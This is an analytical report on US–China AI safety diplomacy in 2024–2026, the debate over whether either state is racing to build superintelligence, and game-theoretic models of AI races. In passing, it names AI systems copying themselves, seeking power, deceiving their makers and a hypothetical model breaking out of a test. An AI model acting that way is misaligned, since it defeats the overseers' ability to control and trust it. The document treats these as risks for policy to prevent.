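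At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, the participants proposed red lines for AI systems. Among other things, these systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction or deceive their makers. Later meetings took place in Venice, Shanghai and London.

Six months after the Beijing meeting, China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* listed self-copying and power-seeking among the risks of AI. The scientists may have influenced the framework, since some of them also advise the Chinese government. But Western researchers had been publishing on both dangers for years, and the committee could have read their work. Historians would need drafts of the framework or interviews with the people who wrote it to settle the question.

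Other experts have concentrated on weapons. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began talks on military AI in 2019. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The talks may have helped bring this about, but the commitment was easy for the United States to make because it had already adopted human control as its policy in 2022.

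Participants in Track II talks usually already take the danger seriously, so their agreement with each other is little evidence that the talks could persuade a sceptical general. The talks may be most useful afterwards, when participants go home and make the argument to officials who would never accept it from a foreigner.

### Soviet and American scientists on missile defence

The Cold War offers a well-documented case. In January 1964 Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann brought a paper to a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India. Scientists from both sides discussed nuclear weapons at these conferences. Ruina and Gell-Mann argued that building missile defences was dangerous because the other side would respond by building more missiles to get through them.

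In 1967 the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow. Its leaders had good reason to be suspicious of American arguments against it, because the United States had far more long-range missiles and would benefit if the Soviet Union gave it up. That February the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told reporters in London that weapons which protect people do not cause an arms race. President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade him otherwise in June at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. The State Department's published records of the meeting show that Kosygin wanted any talks to cover offensive missiles as well.

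A month later Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, took up the American argument. In a secret letter of 21 July 1967, he urged the party leadership to take the Americans "at their word" and agree that neither country would build a large missile defence. He also asked permission to publish an article that might help American scientists restrain their hawks. The leadership refused. Gennady Gorelik describes the letter in *The Metamorphosis of Andrei Sakharov* (1999).

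In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites with 100 interceptors at each site. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts between scientists helped change Soviet policy. The Soviet Union eventually accepted a position very close to the one its scientists had heard from American colleagues, and some of those scientists had access to Soviet leaders.

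Other causes could explain the treaty. Moscow's missile defence system was expensive and worked poorly. The United States had decided to build a missile defence of its own, and on 24 June 1968 the Senate voted to keep funding it. Three days later the Soviet foreign minister announced that his government was ready for talks. Fear of an American missile defence may have influenced Soviet leaders more than the American argument did.

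Sakharov's letter shows that a rival's argument can persuade a leading expert on the other side, even when the rival stands to benefit. But the leadership turned him down, so persuading the expert may not be enough. Eight years passed between the Udaipur paper and the treaty, and people who expect superintelligence within a few years can't count on having that long.

AI is also harder to check than missile defence was. Satellites could photograph the large radars and launchers the treaty limited, but they can't show what is running in a data centre. The argument over missile defence was about how a rival would respond to a weapon both sides understood, whereas experts still disagree about whether superintelligence would escape control.

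### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The 2026 talks followed a disappointing start. After the Geneva meeting in 2024, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive", but the two sides issued no joint statement. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results of these early talks modest. Geopolitechs notes that the diplomats who manage relations with the United States led China's delegation, while the American delegation included specialists in AI safety. MacCarthy and Schonander want both delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts next time.

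#### May

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two leaders had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments.

Trump was less definite, telling Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was "a little hard" to agree on them while the two countries were competing. Bessent told CNBC that the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists. The danger of such groups getting these models is probably the easiest for rivals to discuss, because neither has to ask the other to slow down.

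The United States and China had little reason to trust each other. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a White House memo that accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Fudan University (2026), however, judged that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI were promising even though competition was intensifying.

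#### September

*Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported plans for the first official US-China talks devoted entirely to AI since Trump returned to office. According to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, Chinese and US teams discussed AI during broader consultations on trade.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On 24 September Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The same day, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", which suggests he wanted more than Trump had described.

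The governments announced an agreement at the end of the visit. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts.

| | Washington's text | Beijing's text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
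| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's text did not use the term. Its foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of words, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

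The different understandings of "super intelligence" could cause trouble later. If the American and Chinese governments promised never to let "super intelligence" run without human supervision, American officials might think the promise covered every AI system, while Chinese officials thought it covered only future systems far more capable than people. Each government could then accuse the other of cheating.

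The incident channel between China and the US is the most practical result so far. Some people have compared it with the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz points out that China and the US have not explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would tell each other. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

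The channel could also make warnings more credible. If an American model broke out of a test and Washington promptly told Beijing how it happened, the report would be better evidence of danger than a speech, because it would embarrass the United States and Chinese scientists could examine the details. Using the channel only to complain about the other country's models would not persuade anyone.

#### November

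In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also said nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries. The new chip restrictions followed six days later.

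Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination "to guard against safety risks" of AI and to ensure it always remains under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said at the wider summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, but accepted that its harmful elements needed careful management. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump also told NBC both leaders favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not discussed what these would be.

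The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". This would extend the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons to other weapons. But Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention it, and Bessent did not explain what counts as "major". Until Beijing confirms the agreement in its own words, other governments can't be sure what China has accepted.

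By November, Xi was publicly warning of the danger and Trump needed convincing. Trump and Bessent say that the United States is well ahead in AI, so an American official may suspect that China wants shared rules so it can catch up. This is the problem from the invented example with the countries reversed. Xi could make his warning more believable in the same ways, for instance by letting foreign experts test Chinese models before release or by reporting a serious Chinese accident through the new channel.

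Both leaders may also welcome the talks for reasons unrelated to AI. Geopolitechs argues that China treated the 2024 dialogue largely as a way to steady relations with the United States, much as it had used talks on climate change. Continued meetings are therefore poor evidence that either government has become more worried about catastrophe.

### What other governments can do

Countries that are not competing to lead in AI have less to gain from a false warning, which may make them more believable. But they also have fewer ways to make Washington or Beijing listen. Some of them can bring the two sides' experts together. In 2025 Singapore hosted researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere, and the resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists the technical problems they agreed to prioritize.

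China and the United States are also building groups of their own. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. In June, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement favouring growth in AI. Countries in one camp may reject a safety proposal only because it came from the other.

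Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, is again seeking an international agreement on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's call for all nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. In 2027, Britain will lead the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. It plans to use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

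The promise of human oversight would be the easiest for every member to sign, since Trump's and Xi's governments both say they already support it. Disclosure and independent checks would do more to convince a doubtful government, because they would produce evidence it could examine, but they are much harder to negotiate. The G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block the compact if he saw it as the kind of global regulation he rejected in Shenzhen.

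Britain could strengthen its case by accepting strict rules first. A parliamentary committee called for a British AI law in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Ministers may fear that companies would move their work elsewhere if Britain acted alone. But that risk would make a British law persuasive, because a government would be unlikely to take it without believing its own warning.

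## Are the United States and China racing to build superintelligence?

American AI companies are racing each other towards superintelligence, and some Chinese companies now say they want to build it too. The American and Chinese governments compete in AI for wealth and military strength. As of late 2026, there is little evidence that either government has made it a national project to reach superintelligence first, but the evidence about China is changing quickly and Beijing could be hiding some of it.

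### Four contests with one name

People use "the AI race" for at least four different contests, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

| Who competes, and for what | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Companies, for the most capable AI | Companies spend more or release sooner when a rival gains, and say they can't slow down alone |
| States, for economic advantage | Subsidies, export controls, and efforts to make other countries depend on national technology |
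| States, for military AI | Weapons, budgets and doctrine that each side justifies by pointing to the other |
| States, to reach superintelligence first | An official goal with money and a deadline, computing power pooled under state direction, and growing secrecy |

A Chinese subsidy for factory robots, for example, is evidence that China wants more productive factories, but almost no evidence about whether it wants to build superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares economic competition over AI to securing oil, and military competition to building nuclear weapons. A government will sell its AI widely if it wants customers, but guard it if it is preparing for war.

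Two countries can be racing even if neither would gain by winning. AI Impacts gives the example of champions who play chess furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their strategy is badly mistaken. If nobody can control superintelligence, a country that rushes to build it first is making a similar mistake.

### Why being first might matter

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first country to build superintelligence could rule the rest. Its companies would first build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at most mental tasks. AGI would then take over and speed up AI research, turning a small lead into a large one. The leading country would use its AI to invent new weapons and defences, perhaps including a missile shield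 that could stop a nuclear counterattack, and could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself. The doctrine assumes that people stay in control of the AI throughout.

Suppose the ability of AI doubles every 12 months and the United States is three months ahead. American AI is then

2^(3/12) ≈ 1.19

times as capable as Chinese AI, a modest advantage. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same three months would make it

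2^(3/1) = 8

times as capable. But China would still reach the American level three months later. The lead would be decisive only if the United States could use it within those three months to stop China from catching up.

Many analysts doubt that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no finish line, and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. It estimates that the best Chinese models are two to three months behind the best American ones, compared with 12 to 14 months previously. The real gap may be wider, because American companies have models they haven't released. An analyst at the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. *The Race to What?*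 (Bauschard, 2026) objects that Dario Amodei, who has warned of a Chinese lead, doesn't explain how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, which also depends on factories, energy and alliances.

A government that shares these doubts has little reason to sprint for superintelligence, but it still has ordinary reasons to want good AI.

### Where the story came from

American fears of losing an AI race to China date mainly from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, traces how American companies and officials responded to the plan. *The New Yorker* reported that in 2017 Sam Altman asked intelligence officials for billions of dollars in public funding for OpenAI, saying that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project",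 and that one official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

Chinese leaders also used competitive language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Xi Jinping's October 2018 order to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. The paper doesn't connect the order to superintelligence, and Xi could have given it because he wanted better factories or drones.

The idea of a race to AGI spread through Washington after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some officials in the Biden administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would hold lasting power. In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case to a wide audience in his essay "Situational Awareness".

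In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, directly called for a race to AGI by recommending "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, also advised the head of Palantir, which sells AI to the armed forces.

The Trump administration adopted the word "race", but mostly to mean a competition to spread American technology rather than to build superintelligence. Its July 2025 AI action plan had "Winning the Race" on the cover, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes, and began by declaring a race for "global dominance". The plan's main aim was for other countries to adopt American technology. David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, defined winning as the world running on American rather than Chinese technology. Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent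 AGI a harmful distraction.

Trump came closest to the commission's proposal in November 2025, when he launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. But the mission is a programme to use AI in scientific research, and the order that created it did not set AGI as the goal.

Politicians and company heads often don't say which race they mean. In May 2025, senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both spoke of beating China. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for measures to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". The next month, Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" None of these statements shows that the speaker has a plan to reach superintelligence first. Trump has also decided to call all AI "super intelligence", which makes such statements even harder to interpret.

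### The case that Americans invented the race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story that China is racing to build superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He writes that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win". He accepts that AI might one day give its leader a lasting advantage, but argues that China isn't currently competing for it.

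*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), which he wrote with Liu, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor Shakeel Hashim, describes technology companies and investors as "power brokers" who shaped the story and used it to get policies they wanted. Liu's article, which is based largely on that paper, gives examples:

- Palantir and Scale AI warned of Chinese military AI while seeking defence work. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale won one worth $249 million.
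- Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after his essay. It now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly invested in the chips, energy and data centres he had said the country needed.
- OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the 2025 action plan, and gave competition with China as a reason for more data centres and looser copyright rules.

These examples show who benefited, but a company can profit from a real threat. Companies have also used the story to support opposite demands. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China falls behind, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its chips to the world.

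Some of the most influential believers had no obvious commercial motive. They feared superintelligence, and they helped persuade Washington that it was in a race to build it. Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, helped prepare the chip controls of October 2022. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two research organisations that shaped the Biden administration's thinking. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as Liu discloses.

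*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of academic and policy writing by He and Heeks, found that talk of an AI cold war arises largely because officials and commentators treat AI as a matter of national security and ideology. This supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of where the rhetoric came from, but finding out whether China is racing requires looking at what it plans and does.

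### What Chinese plans contain

China's most detailed national strategy for AI, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It is a plan to use AI across the economy, and it targets over 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI but commits China only to "explore development paths" for it. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, had a specific goal and nearly unlimited funds.

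China's main economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. A country can benefit from electricity without being the first to have it, as long as it connects enough factories and homes. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise describes officials as focused on spreading AI through the economy in ways they can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing on other measures, including efficiency and the use of AI in machines.

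In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke add that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted in 2025 that AGI was near. They found no sign of a state project to build it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and Liu note that the Chinese government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, a step that a state programme would probably need because China has too few advanced chips to divide among many companies.

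The phrase "general AI" in Chinese documents is ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The term literally means "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and an official may use it for a model that can serve many industries. The Politburo's statement shows that the subject had reached China's top leaders three years before the Five-Year Plan, but it doesn't show that they wanted to build superintelligence.

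*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also concludes that China does not yet appear to be racing to build superintelligence. It notes that neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race.

### The case that China is racing

#### What the laboratories want

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Automated research of this kind is the first step in the dominance doctrine.

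The same article suggests that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, and adds that this could change quickly. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Party theorists evidently no longer dismiss the possibility as an American fantasy. But a government that believes superintelligence is possible might decide to prevent it instead of building it.

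Companies can also have ambitions their governments don't share. OpenAI wanted to build AGI for years before anyone in the White House cared. But the Chinese government has much more power over its companies than the American government has over its own, and could turn their existing projects into a national one.

#### Money and chips

Amadori and colleagues cite a Chinese government announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI and robotics. Not all of this is for AI, and Chinese announcements of this kind often cover many years and count money that local governments and private investors are expected to add. The Chinese AI company Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

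China's modest spending may reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that American export controls made AI development in China more expensive and uncertain, and links the controls to a turn to models that need less computing power. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for laboratories with so few advanced chips. If the shortage does explain the modest spending, Chinese laboratories might behave much more like American ones once they had enough chips.

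But China's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips while it develops its own suggests that it isn't rushing to build superintelligence. A government that thought superintelligence was two years away would probably buy every good chip it could get. China's choice fits a longer plan that puts protecting its own chipmakers ahead of speed. Distrust may also play a part. The Chinese government had summoned Nvidia to explain a suspected security flaw in its chips, which the company denied (UTS, 2025).

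#### Models that anyone can download

Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls this a Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and money, to make the rest of the world dependent. The committee finds that the models perform nearly as well as the best American ones and are already widely used in the United States.

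This is good evidence of economic competition but not of a sprint to superintelligence, because a country that wanted a decisive lead would be unlikely to give its best models to its rival. The committee also concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, for instance by training a Chinese model on an American model's answers. A laboratory can stay close behind its rivals this way, but it would need something more to overtake them.

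China may be aiming to follow the United States closely rather than overtake it. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* quotes a visitor to Beijing in 2024 who met investors and technologists quietly confident that China would not fall "way behind" on AGI, and who said there were national plans to build the data centres and chips it would need. This account is second-hand and its sources are unnamed, but the strategy makes sense, because China could let American companies pay for the expensive mistakes and then copy what worked. An American official watching China build data centres might find it hard to tell whether it planned to come a close second or to win.

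#### Could China be hiding a programme?

Some people who think China may be racing give little weight to its published plans. They argue that no government would announce a project to dominate the world, and note that the Manhattan Project didn't appear in American budget documents.

Secrecy can leave traces, though. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Chinese AI laboratories, by contrast, still publish papers and models that American researchers study closely.

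Amadori and colleagues cite reports that Chinese authorities warned AI leaders not to travel to the United States, where they might reveal secrets or be detained. A government guarding a secret programme would give this warning, but so would one worried about hostage-taking in a trade dispute.

China could hide the purpose of an AI programme more easily than its size. Chip purchases, power stations and large buildings are hard to conceal, but a foreign observer can't tell whether a data centre is serving customers or training a system to improve itself. The lack of evidence therefore counts strongly against a huge secret project but only weakly against a smaller one inside an existing company.

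### Is the American government racing?

The United States has talked about a race far more than China, but its actions have been inconsistent. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American policy as an effort to slow Chinese companies' development of advanced models. Yet Trump's government allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it hasn't consistently tried to race. In November 2026, the government tightened the chip rules again.

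The United States also may not need a government programme to build superintelligence, and the government could help to produce it without deciding to. American companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, many with the stated aim of building AGI or superintelligence, and the action plan promised to speed up construction and remove regulations.

### Where each contest stands in late 2026

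AI companies are racing each other. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes the race as barely controlled, and the executives who called for a slowdown in September said that none of them could safely slow down alone. To show that the race had stopped, several leading companies would have to hold back their models for months in a way outsiders could confirm.

The two governments are also openly engaged in an economic contest. In August 2026 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission warned that China was treating data as a national asset. According to Guancha's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a hostile account from a Chinese news site, the commission pointed to data from Chinese factories that could help train robots, and to exchanges in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing where companies offer their data for sale. Its vice-chair, Mike Kuiken, wanted Congress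 to draw up a national data strategy in response. Magnier's *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (2026) reports that witnesses at a House hearing in June said decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing. The contest would end only if the two countries stopped treating each other's technology as a threat, and neither shows any sign of doing so.

Both countries are building military AI with the other in mind. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In 2023 the Pentagon began Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous weapons, with the stated aim of offsetting China's larger numbers. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Most of this work concerns drones, targeting and intelligence analysis, which don't require superintelligence. Limits that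 each side could check would be a reason to think the contest was easing, but the two leaders' reported agreement on human involvement in military decisions doesn't yet provide any.

No one has proven that the United States and China are racing to reach superintelligence first. Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that China had not entered such a race when he wrote, and the plans published since support him. But much of his evidence dates from before Chinese laboratories began to talk openly about AI that improves itself, so it is safer to say that the race has not yet begun than to call it a "fiction".

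If China's leaders set a date for AGI and a budget to match, or moved computing power from ordinary businesses to one or two laboratories, that would suggest China had started to race. It would also be a warning if Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models, especially if their leading researchers stopped publishing at the same time, or if China bought large numbers of foreign chips after years of favouring its own. The clearest sign that the United States had started to race would be Congress funding the programme that the commission proposed in 2024, or the government taking over a leading laboratory and classifying its work.

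## Does talk of a race make rushed development more likely?

Talk of a race could well make rushed development more likely, because a government that expects its rival to rush has more reason to rush. Simple models and the Cold War show how this can happen. But nobody has shown that race talk has made AI development less careful, and some past arms races began without any public talk.

### How the talk could come true

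Suppose an American president announces that the United States must beat China to superintelligence. Chinese leaders had been planning to spread ordinary AI through their factories. They now fear that the Americans will soon be able to dominate them, so they order one laboratory to catch up in secret. American spies notice that its researchers have stopped publishing. Officials in Washington now have real evidence of a Chinese project, so they skip a safety test that would have delayed the next American model by three months.

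*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was an early warning about the dangers of both talk of an AI race and an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, similarly argues that talk of an AI arms race misjudges the risks and adds new ones. *Mainframes*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that such a race could lead governments to misread each other.

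In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain why one country's racing could lead a rival to race too. The rival may decide it must race to avoid being dominated. It may also wrongly conclude that an agreement to hold back is impossible and stop seeking one. They call the result a possible "self-fulfilling prophecy".

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues applied this to China, which they think may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. They expect a race to leave less time for learning how to control superintelligence, and to draw money and staff away from that work. Secrecy would hinder public debate, and American and Chinese researchers would find it harder to work together on safety. Even if most developers were careful, the least cautious one could cause a disaster that affects everybody.

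Some Americans already use the race as an argument against safety rules. In an essay opposing such rules, quoted in Transformer, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk from AI. Talk of a race could reduce caution in this way, though Andreessen might have opposed the rules anyway.

The argument is weakest on China's response. Americans have talked about an AI race since 2017, yet China's published plans still concentrate on spreading AI through the economy, which suggests that talk alone has not been enough to start a race to superintelligence. Chinese officials may pay more attention to chip controls and American data centres than to speeches. Talk could have more effect now that superintelligence seems closer, because a country is more likely to join a race it thinks somebody could soon win.

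### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of such a race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

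The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner's AI comes into use. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. A team values a rival's safe success as much as its own if *e* is 0, and thinks it as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

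Suppose there are two teams and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each expects to win half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, which costs *ε*/2. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at

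*s* = *μ* / (2*e*)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(2*e*), or zero if *μ* is at least 2*e*. With *n* teams, *n* replaces the 2, so the danger increases with the number of teams.

If each of two teams knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster (for *μ* below 1 + *e*) is

1 − 2*μ* / [3(1 + *e*)]

If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one sets its safety at its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is then

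1 − *μ*/(3*e*) + (*μ* − *e*)³/(3*eμ*²)

where the last term applies only if *μ* is greater than *e*. With *μ* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the two teams know | Hostility 1 | Hostility 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' | 67% | 42% |

Hostility raises the danger in every row. Knowing where the teams stand can raise it too, because a team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, has a strong reason to cut safety. A team that doesn't know where it stands might already be far ahead, so it has less reason to take that risk.

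At a hostility of 0.5, two teams that know both teams' capabilities are safer than two that know only their own, because they sometimes discover a large gap between them and have less need to rush. The article's abstract is therefore too simple when it says that danger increases the more teams know.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. A team with the higher score no longer always wins. Its chance of winning is

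1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, the stronger team wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, and 99 per cent if *m* is 50. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads decide them. Knowing both sides' capabilities is more dangerous than knowing only one's own only in races of that kind.

Although these models do not directly address speeches, their results suggest which speeches would do the most harm. Leaders have the most reason to cut safety if they believe both that a small lead decides everything and that a rival's safe success is almost as bad as a disaster. A politician who says that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world implies the first belief, and one who says that a Chinese victory would be the end of freedom implies the second.

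Real governments may not calculate like this, and some precautions make AI more useful instead of slowing its development. Armstrong and colleagues say that more realistic models would need to confirm their conclusions.

### An example with numbers

Suppose the United States is ahead of China and can either be careful or rush. A careful winner has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and a rushed winner has a 20 per cent chance. American leaders value a safe American win at 1, a safe Chinese win at 0.2 and a disaster at 0.

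If China is careful, the United States wins 90 per cent of the time by being careful too, and always wins by rushing. Care is then worth

0.9 × 0.95 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.2 ≈ 0.87

and rushing is worth 0.80. If China rushes, the United States wins 30 per cent of the time with care and 70 per cent by rushing.

| | China is careful | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is careful | 0.87 | 0.40 |
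| The United States rushes | 0.80 | 0.61 |

So American leaders should be careful if they expect China to be careful, and rush if they expect it to rush. But rushing becomes the better choice once they put the chance that China will rush above about 26 per cent. Race talk could therefore change their decision even if they thought it was probably wrong.

Hostility matters as much as belief. If American leaders valued a safe Chinese win at more than about 0.86, they would do better to be careful even if China rushed, because they would rather lose to a safe rival than risk causing the disaster themselves.

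Now suppose Chinese leaders have the same values in reverse. If the United States is careful, being careful too is worth only 0.27 to them, because they would usually lose, while rushing is worth 0.62. They would rush whatever the Americans said. They would match American care only if they valued a safe American win at more than about 0.82. In this example, then, race talk can start a race only with a rival that isn't already very hostile, because a very hostile rival that is behind will race anyway.

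In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing how many rounds they would play. People who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. The data did not support the planned comparison between higher and lower levels of risk. Volunteers in a game are very different from heads of government, but the result suggests that telling a country it is losing could be more harmful than telling it that it is in a race.

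### When a rival's intentions matter

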